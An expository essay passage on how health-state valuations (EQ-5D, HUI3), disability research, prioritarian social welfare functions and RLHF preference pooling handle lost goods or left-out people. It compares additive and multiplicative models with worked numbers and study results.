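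The usual way to value a health state is the *time trade-off*, in which a respondent compares ten years in that state with a shorter life in full health. If she considers ten years in extreme pain as good as four years in full health, the state has a value of 0.4 on a scale where full health is 1 and being dead is 0.

Some states seem worse than being dead, and for these a newer version of the task adds ten healthy years at the start. The respondent compares ten healthy years followed by ten years in the state with x healthy years followed by death. When she finds the two equally good, the value of the state is (x − 10)/10. If x is four, for example, the value is −0.6. The value can't go below −1, because she has only ten healthy years to give up. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of this version on 121 people, 95 percent of whom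 found it easy to understand.

Answers to the time trade-off depend partly on how people feel about the distant future. Someone who cares little about her last few years will readily give them up for better health, which makes the condition look worse than she thinks it is. Some researchers use the standard gamble instead, but those answers depend partly on people's attitudes to risk.

### The first extreme problem costs the most

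In 1993, researchers interviewed about 3,000 British adults, each of whom valued 13 states from a set of 42. Dolan's *Modelling valuations for health states* (1997) used the answers to estimate a value for all 243 states. The model deducts something for each problem, depending on its severity, plus 0.081 for any departure from full health. It also deducts 0.269 if any dimension is at its worst level. Researchers call this extra deduction N3, and it applies only once, however many dimensions are at their worst. For extreme pain alone, and for extreme pain with extreme anxiety or depression, the values are

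- 11131: 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.269 = 0.264
- 11133: 1 − 0.081 − 0.386 − 0.236 − 0.269 = 0.028

The main alternative to the EQ-5D is the Health Utilities Index Mark 3 (HUI3), for which David Feeny and colleagues published a scoring formula in 2002. It covers eight attributes, including vision, hearing, emotion and pain. According to *Cross-sectional validation of the PROMIS-Preference scoring system*, the formula is based on standard gambles by adults in Hamilton, Ontario. It gives each level of each attribute a multiplier:

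utility = 1.371 × (the eight multipliers multiplied together) − 0.371

An attribute with no problem has a multiplier of 1. The multiplier is 0.55 for the worst level of pain and 0.46 for the worst level of emotion, which is being so unhappy that life is not worthwhile.

| State | EQ-5D | HUI3 |
|---|---|---|
| Worst pain only | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| Worst mood only | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.03 | −0.02 |
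| Both, if the separate losses added up | −0.32 | −0.36 |
| Every dimension at its worst | −0.59 | −0.36 |

In both systems, having both problems lowers the value by less than the sum of the two separate losses. Under the EQ-5D, extreme pain lowers the value by 0.74 for someone otherwise healthy but by only 0.39 for someone who already has extreme depression. The loss from a single extreme problem averages 0.60 across the five dimensions. If the five losses added up to the total loss for state 33333, in which all five problems are extreme, they would average 0.32.

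We would expect this pattern from complements, because freedom from pain is worth more to people whose mood is good. We can measure its strength with a formula decision theorists use to test for additive utility, U = a·h + b·f + c·h·f. Here h is good mood, f is freedom from pain, and U runs from 0 for the state with both problems to 1 for full health. On this scale, c is 0.36 for the EQ-5D and 0.33 for HUI3. It would be 0 for a plain sum and 1 for a pure product, so both systems are about a third of the way from a sum to a product.

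Neither makes any attribute essential. HUI3 multiplies its attributes together, but its worst level of pain multiplies the score by 0.55, whereas having no friendship multiplied the town's score by zero. Relief from other problems can therefore make up for extreme pain. For example, HUI3 scores someone in the worst pain with no other problem higher than someone in the worst mood with no pain.

The method may explain part of the pattern. The British researchers rescaled the answers for states worse than death so that none could fall below −1. A respondent who already rates a state near the bottom of the scale can't lower the rating much when the researcher adds another problem, so later problems will seem to add little. This limit can't explain why extreme pain alone lowers the rating by as much as 0.74, though.

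### Newer scoring systems mostly add up the losses

A later version of the questionnaire, the EQ-5D-5L, has five levels per dimension and 3,125 states. *A systematic review of the methodologies and modelling approaches* (Rowen, Mukuria and McDool, 2022) covers the scoring systems for 27 countries. Only three include an extra term for severe problems. Two others use a model that researchers call multiplicative, but it only multiplies each dimension's weight by the weight of its severity level, and still adds up the results across dimensions.

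The latest British set is probably additive as well. The plan for it, *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2023), included testing terms like N3. But the abstract of *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* (Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues, 2026) mentions only a type of regression that allows for answers at the −1 limit. In *EQ-5D population norms for England*, Cheng, Li and Thakumar (2026) compare the new set with an additive one published for England in 2017. They split each person's difference in score into five parts, one for each dimension. If the new set contained a term like N3, these parts would not add up to the full difference.

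Since 27 August 2026, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's health service on which treatments to fund, has used the new set for adults. Its worst state has a value of −0.567, close to the old set's −0.594. But if the new set is additive, the losses from the five extreme problems add up to 1.567, so each problem alone lowers the value by an average of 0.31. In the old set, the average was 0.60. The new set would therefore put the loss from completely losing one part of health at about half the old set's figure, even though the two sets give nearly the same value to losing all five.

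This doesn't show that health losses add up. The 2023 plan explains that the states were chosen to suit an additive model, and that estimating every interaction would take an unmanageable number of states. The plan reports no known evidence that such interactions were needed. But the design has few states in which one thing is terrible and everything else is fine, so it is unlikely to produce that evidence.

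### Happiness among people who are locked in

The respondents in these studies mostly had to imagine the states they valued. People with *locked-in syndrome* live in one of the worst of those states. The syndrome usually follows a stroke in the brainstem and leaves people conscious but unable to speak or to move much apart from their eyes. Their mobility, self-care and usual activities are all at the worst level. If they have no pain or depression, they are in state 33311, which has a 1997 British value of 0.028. At that value, the public would exchange ten years in that state for about 15 weeks in full health.

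In a study published in 2011, Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues surveyed members of a French association for locked-in syndrome about their quality of life. They invited 168 members, of whom 91 (54 percent) replied and 65 gave usable answers. These 65 rated their own quality of life on a scale from −5, the worst period of their lives before the illness, to +5, the best. By this measure, 47 of them (72 percent) were happy.

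*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation, and Their Implications for Well-Being* adds that 82 percent of those who answered were satisfied with their personal relationships, but 40 percent were dissatisfied with their participation in social life, and only 21 percent spent most of the day on activities they considered important. Seven percent wished for euthanasia, but 58 percent said they would not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped.

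The answer about resuscitation complicates the high happiness scores. The time trade-off measures how much people want more years in a given state, and more than half of these respondents would refuse resuscitation that might give them more years. Some may have feared further brain damage, and some healthy people refuse resuscitation too. Still, a person can be happy with her life and not especially want it prolonged, so a low time trade-off value doesn't strictly contradict a high happiness score.

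The share of the 168 who were happy could be anywhere from 28 percent, if everyone who didn't answer was unhappy, to 89 percent, if they were all happy. People too depressed or too ill to spell out answers with their eyes were presumably less likely to take part.

A later study followed 39 people with the syndrome from 2007 to 2013. Nearly three quarters said their quality of life had stayed the same or improved, and how physically handicapped they were at the start did not predict how they rated their lives at the end. This makes it less likely that the good ratings were a passing mood, but the comparison leaves out anyone who died between the two surveys.

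Pain seems to matter a lot even to people who have adjusted to paralysis. The *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome* found that 25 of 51 participants had pain that affected their quality of life, sleep and thinking, and that most of them did not tell the clinical staff. On the 1997 scale, adding extreme pain to state 33311 lowers its value from 0.028 to −0.358.

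### Before and after a disability

The surveys of people with locked-in syndrome have no ratings from before the illness, so they can't show how much satisfaction people lost or regained. Gilbert notes in *Adaptation to disability* that the more optimistic studies tended to assume a high rating meant a return to normal, while studies with data from before the disability found less recovery.

In *Does Happiness Adapt?* (2007), Oswald and Powdthavee followed people in the British Household Panel Survey from year to year. They counted people as disabled if they were too sick or disabled to work. They classed those who could still do housework, climb stairs, dress themselves and walk for ten minutes as moderately disabled, and the rest as severely disabled.

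The study could follow 61 people for at least five years around the onset of a disability. Their average life satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 7, was about 4.8 in the two years before, 3.7 in the year they became disabled and 4.1 two years later, a recovery of about a third of the fall.

Oswald and Powdthavee then ran regressions on the larger sample to allow for income, age and other circumstances. The next table shows the estimated effect on life satisfaction when a disability begins and after it has lasted three years.

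| | At the start | After three years | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, same person over time | −0.41 | −0.20 | About half |
| Severe, same person over time | −0.60 | −0.41 | About a third |
| Moderate, also comparing people | −0.63 | −0.77 | None |
| Severe, also comparing people | −0.96 | −1.06 | None |

The upper two rows use only changes within each person's life, while the lower two also compare disabled people with everyone else. People who later became disabled were already less satisfied than average, perhaps because their health was getting worse, so comparing them with other people can attribute an earlier gap to the disability. That is a good reason to prefer the upper rows, but a result that disappears when researchers change a standard assumption is not very secure. In a 2007 paper based on the same British survey and a German one, Richard Lucas reported moderate to large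 falls in life satisfaction followed by little adaptation. Oswald and Powdthavee think the different statistical methods explain the disagreement but say they can't be certain.

They also tested whether disability changed the effect of income on satisfaction and found no statistically significant difference. If extra money raises satisfaction as much for disabled people as for others, money and physical ability contribute separately to satisfaction. But the test may have been too weak to detect a moderate interaction like the one Finkelstein and her colleagues found between chronic disease and spending.

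### Why the people affected give higher ratings

The survey of people with locked-in syndrome counts against the idea that movement is essential, since if well-being were a product of different goods, almost no movement would mean almost no happiness. But the survey doesn't show that these people have found substitutes for movement. If well-being is a sum of separate contributions, they may simply have kept what they were already getting from other goods. To show substitution, researchers would need to find that something else, such as time with family, had increased and had made up for part of the loss.

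Healthy people may also judge a health state too harshly because its description lists only what is missing. Someone who reads "confined to bed" and "unable to wash or dress" may not think of the music, conversation and visits that remain. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, report that patients' quality of life is better than relatives and caregivers tend to assume. Relatives know about the visits, so unfamiliarity with the patient's life can't fully explain why they underestimate it.

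Another possibility is that people change their standards. A woman who says 7 out of 10 may mean 7 for someone in her condition. Bruno and colleagues reduced this problem by tying the ends of the scale to periods each person remembered, though memories can also change. Oswald and Powdthavee point out that long-disabled people in their data remained less satisfied than before, which would be odd if they had fully reset their scale. A separate questionnaire on mental distress also showed a recovery.

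A change in what people care about is different from a change in how they use a scale. Someone who used to love climbing may come to care more about chess. In the CES formula, her weight on physical ability has fallen, but σ could still be just as low. She is really better off than she would have been with her old preferences, but this doesn't show that chess could have compensated her when she still loved climbing. To judge how bad it would be to leave out a value, we therefore have to choose between the preferences people have now and the ones they would have afterwards. Most countries' health values are based on how the general public imagines being in different states of health. Sweden's EQ-5D-5L values are based on how almost 26,000 people rated their own health. Sweden is also one of the three countries whose scoring keeps an extra term for severe problems.

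A loss could also look milder than it is if the people who cope worst with it die before anyone surveys them. People who find life with locked-in syndrome unbearable, for example, may refuse a ventilator or a feeding tube. This bias is less likely to affect Oswald and Powdthavee's study, because they checked who left their sample and found that becoming disabled did not make people significantly more likely to drop out the following year.

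Finally, hardly any of these people had lost the good completely. People with locked-in syndrome can't wash or feed themselves, but carers do it for them, and many communicate by moving their eyes while someone else reads out the alphabet. They still benefit from other people's movement. If everyone became paralysed at once, nobody could provide that help, and the loss would be far worse than you would infer from 65 individual ratings.

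### Life with very little company

Much of this help comes from other people, so company may be harder to do without than movement. Prisoners in solitary confinement typically spend at least 22 hours a day alone in a cell, with little human contact apart from guards.

A 2014 study by Fatos Kaba and colleagues covered almost 245,000 admissions to New York City jails. Only 7.3 percent of the admissions included any solitary confinement, but that group accounted for 53.3 percent of the acts of self-harm. After allowing for serious mental illness, length of stay, age and ethnicity, Kaba's team estimated that prisoners punished with solitary were about 6.9 times as likely to harm themselves. Solitary may not have caused all of this, because jails use it to punish people who break rules, and they may already be in more distress. Some prisoners also hurt themselves to get moved out, which is strong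 evidence that they hate solitary but weaker evidence of what it does to their minds.

A Colorado study, by contrast, found that men in long-term segregation did not get worse on average. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed about 250 men for a year, some in segregation and others in ordinary prison. Most of the change was a small early improvement, which also occurred in the comparison groups. The psychologist Craig Haney and other critics objected that many of the comparison prisoners had also spent time in isolation, so the groups were less different than they looked.

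Even a perfect study of solitary confinement would provide little evidence about whether other goods can substitute for company. Prisoners in isolation also lose exercise, work, daylight and most of their choices, so they have few goods left that could make up for the missing company. The harm might come from losing all of these together rather than from losing company alone.

Studies of children in institutions come somewhat closer to separating company from other goods. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, Charles Nelson, Charles Zeanah, Nathan Fox and their colleagues studied 136 young Romanian children who had spent most of their lives in institutions. The children had food and shelter, but a few staff working in shifts looked after many of them at once. The researchers randomly assigned half to foster families and left the others in the usual care. At four and a half, the average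 IQ was 73 in the usual-care group and 81 in the foster group, compared with 109 among local children who had never lived in an institution. Because the assignment was random, earlier differences between the children can't easily explain the eight-point gap. But a foster family provides toys, conversation and better meals as well as affection, and the experiment tested all of these together. Many children in the usual-care group had also left the institutions by age four and a half, which probably made the gap smaller.

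A British study followed 165 children adopted from Romania after its communist government fell. In 2017, Edmund Sonuga-Barke and colleagues reported that those who had spent less than six months in an institution were doing about as well in early adulthood as people adopted within Britain. Those who had stayed longer had far more problems with attention and relationships, although their early cognitive delays had mostly disappeared. About a fifth of them had shown no significant problems at any age, but for most of this group, many years of care from their adoptive families had not fully made up for what they missed at the start.

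Later company did not fully replace earlier company, which is a failure of substitution over time. This evidence doesn't show how adults would fare if they lost most of their company after a normal childhood. It may also understate what children lose when nobody cares for them at all, because even the worst institutions had some staff, and babies who receive no care die.

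## When people rather than attributes are left out

The children in Romanian institutions went without a good that most people have, but an objective can also leave out people. A city that judges its buses by how long passengers wait ignores people who can't afford a ticket, and a company that trains an AI system on its contractors' opinions ignores everyone else's.

Much of the mathematics carries over, because an attribute can be one person's well-being. Neth allows this reading but notes that it assumes the problem of comparing different people's well-being has been solved. Suppose a town has 100 residents, each with one unit of money and a well-being of 1, and the council's register omits one of them. If the council can move money freely, an optimizer takes the missing resident's unit and divides it among the other 99, giving each about 1 percent more money.

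### From the sum to the worst-off person

How much the town has lost depends on its *social welfare function*, a rule that combines the well-being of different people into one measure. The economist John Harsanyi argued in 1955 for the plain sum. If well-being is proportional to money, the sum is still 100 and the town has lost nothing. If well-being is the square root of money, the missing resident loses 1 and the others gain about 0.5 in total, so even the plain sum falls by about 0.5.

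*Prioritarians* hold that a gain in well-being matters more the worse off the recipient is. They apply a concave function to each person's well-being before adding up, so diminishing returns apply twice, once between money and well-being and again between well-being and its moral weight. The best-known family of such functions comes from a 1970 paper by Anthony Atkinson on measuring inequality:

g(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or ln w when ε = 1

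The number ε is called *inequality aversion*. If ε is 0.5, a tiny gain for someone at 0.01 counts 10 times as much as the same gain for someone at 1. It counts 100 times as much if ε is 1, and 10,000 times as much if ε is 2. At ε = 0 we get Harsanyi's sum. At ε = 1 the function ranks outcomes by the product of everyone's well-being, often called the Nash product after John Nash's theory of bargaining. As ε grows without limit, only the worst-off person counts. Economists call this *maximin* and associate it with the philosopher John Rawls, although Rawls applied the idea to resources and opportunities, not to well-being.

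To compare these functions, we can use the *equally distributed equivalent*, the level of well-being that would be just as good as the actual distribution if everyone had it. For N people it is

[(w₁^(1−ε) + … + w_N^(1−ε))/N]^(1/(1−ε))

This is the CES formula with ρ = 1 − ε and a weight of 1/N on each person, so σ = 1/ε. In the table, 100 people start with a well-being of 1, then the well-being of one or ten of them falls and no one else gains.

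| Inequality aversion ε | σ | One person at 0.01 | Ten people at 0.01 | One person at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (sum) | ∞ | 0.990 | 0.901 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.982 | 0.828 | 0.980 |
| 1 (Nash product) | 1 | 0.955 | 0.631 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.503 | 0.092 | 0 |
| No limit (maximin) | 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0 |

Suppose everyone in a town of a hundred people has a well-being of 1, and one person falls to 0.01. At ε = 2, this is about as bad as halving everyone's well-being. In a town of a million, the same fall would lower the equivalent, meaning the level of well-being that would be just as good if everyone had it, only to 0.9999. Under maximin the equivalent is 0.01 in a town of any size, whether one person or ten fall that far.

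Harsanyi's case for adding up people's utilities rests on how people should choose under risk. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) sets out his assumptions: individuals and society both follow the standard axioms for choosing between gambles, society treats people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Only the sum of utilities satisfies all of these assumptions. Researchers who train AI systems use this theorem to justify adding up users' utilities.

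The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) shows a drawback of rejecting the sum. A coin toss will give either Carlie 80 and Dave 20, or the reverse, so each can expect 50. A prioritarian would rather give both of them 50 for certain, because the toss always leaves someone at 20. With ε = 0.5, she would even prefer giving them 46 each for certain, because 80 and 20 are only as good as 45 each. Both Carlie and Dave would then get less than they could expect from the toss.

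This result is awkward, but it assumes that the best gamble for a person is always the one with the highest expected well-being. If Carlie and Dave can reasonably be as cautious about their own lives as the prioritarian is about society, they can reasonably prefer 46 for certain too.

### Whether one person at zero should cancel everyone else

Taken literally, the last column of the table implies that when ε is 1 or more, a world with one person at zero and everyone else flourishing is no better than a world with everyone at zero. Making the others happier wouldn't improve the first world. Prioritarians can't accept this, because they hold that any change that benefits someone and harms nobody is an improvement. They can therefore use the function only if everyone is above zero.

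The zero point is hard to place. Nebel (2021), in *Utils and Shmutils*, points out that in population ethics zero usually stands for a neutral life, one neither worth living nor worth not living. A life of unrelieved suffering would then be below zero, and some people may well have such lives. The Atkinson function is undefined below zero for many values of ε. At ε = 3 it is defined, but it rises as a person below zero becomes more miserable.

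We could instead put zero at the worst possible life, but Nebel doubts that there is one, since any life could contain more suffering. Nebel also shows that putting zero at the lowest level anyone might reach in the available options doesn't work, because adding an option nobody would choose can then reverse the decision. For example, Ann and Bob are equally miserable, and we can give each of them 1 unit of well-being or give Bob alone 3. With their present level as zero and ε = 0.5, helping both is better, because √1 + √1 is more than √0 + √3. Adding a third option that makes each of them 100 units worse off moves zero down by 100. Helping Bob alone is then better, because √100 + √103 is slightly more than √101 + √101.

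Prioritarians can reply by choosing another concave function, such as 1 − e^(−w), which is defined at every level of well-being, positive or negative. With 99 people at 1 and one at zero, it gives an equally distributed equivalent of 0.98. If that person falls to −5, the equivalent drops to −0.61, which is worse than if everyone had a neutral life. So prioritarians can give priority to the worst off without treating zero as a catastrophe, but one person's extreme suffering can still outweigh the moderate happiness of 99 others.

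The legal scholar Matthew Adler, a leading prioritarian, nevertheless prefers the Atkinson family. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, explain that Atkinson functions require a ratio scale for well-being, which has a fixed zero but an arbitrary unit. Doubling everyone's well-being number doesn't change how an Atkinson function ranks outcomes with a fixed population, but it can change the ranking under 1 − e^(−w). Nebel thinks this is a poor reason to rule out other functions, because if we apply the function to quantities such as 2 utils rather than bare numbers such as 2, we can change the unit and adjust the formula to match, as physicists do when they switch from metres to feet.

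Maximin has a more serious problem, because it gives bad answers even when everyone is well above zero. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darsh and many other people have a serious chronic illness, and Darsh also gets tension headaches. A pill can either keep his headaches from getting slightly worse or cure everyone else of the illness. Because Darsh is the worst off, maximin favours using the pill for his headaches, however many other people it could cure.

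The Nash product gives a sensible result in this case. If Darsh falls from 0.50 to 0.49, the product shrinks by 2 percent, while curing one other patient might raise her from 0.51 to 0.80, which increases the product by 57 percent. The main objection to the Nash product is therefore what happens at exactly zero, whereas the objection to maximin applies at every level.

### What changes when the attributes are people

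A woman who loses friendship but gains health bears the loss and enjoys the gain herself, but if the council takes the missing resident's money and makes 99 others slightly better off, that resident receives nothing in return. Rawls complained in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that utilitarians treat a society as if it were one large person. Philosophers call the point behind this complaint the *separateness of persons*. We can use an elasticity of 2 between friendship and health to work out how much extra health would make up for a loss of friendship, but we can use the same elasticity between two people only to work out how large a gain to one of them society would accept in exchange for a loss to the other.

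Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve have also raised the objection against prioritarians. In an example that the encyclopedia discusses, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal chances, and must choose a treatment before she knows which. The treatment for the severe impairment would leave her with a well-being of 4 if her impairment is severe and 7 if it is slight. The treatment for the slight impairment would leave her at 2 or 10. Her expected well-being is 5.5 with the first treatment and 6 with the second, so she has a good reason to choose the second, but a prioritarian who adds up the square roots of well-being would choose the first.

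Suppose that Bernard certainly has the severe impairment, Chimwala certainly has the slight one, and we can treat only one of them. The numbers are the same as in Anandi's case, and the prioritarian gives the same answer and treats Bernard. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that the cases differ because Anandi would be taking a risk for her own benefit, whereas Bernard would go without treatment for Chimwala's.

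One reply comes from Adler's framework, in which each person has a claim to whichever outcome is better for them, and the claim is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. Chimwala would gain 3 and Bernard only 2, but Bernard starts from a much lower level, so his claim can be stronger. Some prioritarians add that the extra weight for being worse off applies only to conflicts between people, which leaves Anandi free to maximize her own prospects. On either view, society may sometimes let one person lose so that others gain, but it has to justify this by comparing their claims, not by treating the others' gains as compensation for the loss.

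People who are left out may have some protection that omitted attributes lack, because others may care about them. Suppose each of the 99 registered residents gains 0.02 units of well-being whenever the missing resident gains 1. Together they gain 1.98, so an optimizer that counts only the 99 would give a unit of money to the missing resident before giving it to one of them. A gain of just over 0.01 each would be enough. But this protects only people whom others know about and like. If the 99 resent the missing resident, the optimizer has an extra reason to harm her.

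Shared goods can also protect a resident who is left off the register. If the council cleans the air for the registered residents, she breathes it as well, and excluding her would free no money. She does much worse if the town spends its money on clinics that admit only registered residents. The proof that omitted attributes end at their minimum values has the same exception.

If the missing resident dies, a function that averages over the living may rise. Under the Nash product, the equivalent was 0.955 with her at 0.01, and it returns to 1 when she dies. Prioritarians avoid this by counting well-being over a person's whole life, so an early death lowers her lifetime well-being but doesn't remove it from the calculation.

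People who might never be born are harder to handle, because they have no well-being level in a population that doesn't include them. If we add up Atkinson values with ε = 2, someone at level w contributes −1/w, so an additional person with a wonderful life at 10 lowers the total by 0.1. With ε = 0.5, every additional life raises the total, but ten lives at 1 are as good as one life at 100, whereas the plain sum would require a hundred. Prioritarianism then favours huge populations with poor lives even more readily than utilitarianism does. Adler and Treich subtract the value of a neutral life, set somewhat above zero, from each person's contribution. If that level is 1, the person at 10 adds 0.9. Nebel notes that the ranking of populations of different sizes then depends on the unit of well-being, which undermines the main reason for choosing an Atkinson function.

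### AI systems trained on pooled preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a method for training chatbots, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to produce the kind that people prefer. The developers usually pool the comparisons without recording who made them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that if the comparisons come from unrepresentative contractors, the result reflects an implicit rule for combining those contractors' preferences rather than the preferences of society.

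In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features of an answer, and that the training questions resemble those the model will face later. Under these assumptions, they show that a model trained on pooled comparisons affects each person's expected welfare exactly as if it answered every question by picking a labeler at random and following that labeler's choice.

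Pooling people's comparisons is not the same as maximizing the sum of their welfare. Suppose nine people prefer answer A by 1 point each, and a tenth prefers answer B by 100 points. If they always choose what they prefer, the pooled model gives answer A 90 percent of the time. Each of the nine gains an average of 0.4 points compared with a coin toss between the answers, while the tenth loses 40. A model that maximized the sum would always give answer B. The pooled model does badly because the comparisons show which answer people prefer but not by how much. Economists call the resulting loss of welfare *distortion*, and *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) studies how to limit it for each group separately when one model serves everyone.

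Maximizing the sum can also harm minorities. If the nine prefer A by 20 points each, the sum is higher under A, and the tenth person loses 50 compared with the coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues propose maximizing the sum subject to a floor on each person's welfare. On this single question, a floor that allows no one to do worse than under the coin toss would force the model to toss the coin, and the nine would lose all their gains. Maximizing a Nash product of gains over the coin toss would also result in a coin toss. With many questions, the model could do better by giving the tenth person her way on those she cares about most. If developers raise the floor to the highest level they can guarantee to everyone, they get maximin, with the sum used to choose between outcomes that are equally good for the worst-off person.

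Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on preferences they had estimated for 2,387 people who compared chatbot answers. Some of these people would have been worse off than with random answers, both under the pooled model and under the model that maximized the sum. Floors prevented this, but they lowered average welfare, and by more the stricter they were. Most of the cost came from a few people whose preferences conflicted sharply with everyone else's. The study measured welfare from a simplified model of each person's choices with 15 features, so it may miss some of what they care about. It didn't test a Nash product. (A training method called Nash learning from human feedback is based on Nash's idea of equilibrium, not on the product.)

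Developers can avoid some conflicts between people's preferences by training separate models. In *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026), Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues simulated 60 raters. A third preferred concise answers, a third detailed ones and a third technical ones. A single reward model, which predicts the answer a rater will prefer, was right 56 percent of the time for one group but only 40 to 41 percent for the other two, which is worse than guessing. When they sorted the raters' comparisons into three clusters and trained a reward model on each, accuracy rose to between 64 and 73 percent.

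Gopinadh and colleagues describe the best-served group as the majority, but they made the groups the same size, so its advantage can't have come from being larger. They also tested only the reward models and didn't train a chatbot. Separate models help only when each person can have their own answer, so they can't settle a shared decision such as who gets a kidney.

Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) test inequality aversion most directly, in *Who Should We Listen to More?* Human answers are expensive, so developers often have an AI system guess what people would prefer and check only some of its guesses with people. Ding and colleagues simulated this using written profiles of imaginary people with synthetic preferences. They could check a fifth of the comparisons and used an Atkinson function to decide whose to check. The function's input was a score from 0 to 1 for how accurately the training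 data represented each profile's preferences.

Setting ε to 0 maximizes the average. Raising it to 6 improved accuracy for the worst-served tenth by only 0.08 to 0.29 percentage points. With ε at 0, doubling the weight on a chosen tenth of the profiles improved accuracy for that group by 9 to 10 points but reduced it somewhat for the rest.

Inequality aversion made so little difference mainly because nobody was badly off to begin with. In the African collection of profiles, average accuracy was 0.82 before any checking, and the worst-served tenth averaged 0.77. Ding and colleagues also add 0.5 to every score, which keeps the function finite at zero. With these numbers, even an ε of 6 gives the worst-served tenth only about a quarter more weight than average. In the town of 100 people, the same ε would give someone at 0.01 a trillion times as much weight as someone at 1. We therefore can't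 learn from this experiment what strong inequality aversion would do for people whom the data barely represent.

The differences were even smaller after Ding and colleagues trained models on the data. In the two collections where they compared four settings of the function, no measure of accuracy varied by more than 0.13 points. Choosing comparisons with their method instead of at random improved both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served tenth by at least 0.37 points. The trained models also became better at predicting the preferences of profiles that had supplied no training data. Real people outside a company's pool of labelers might benefit too if their preferences resemble those of people in it. People with unusual preferences probably would not. A floor can't protect them either, because developers can set one only for people whose preferences they have measured.
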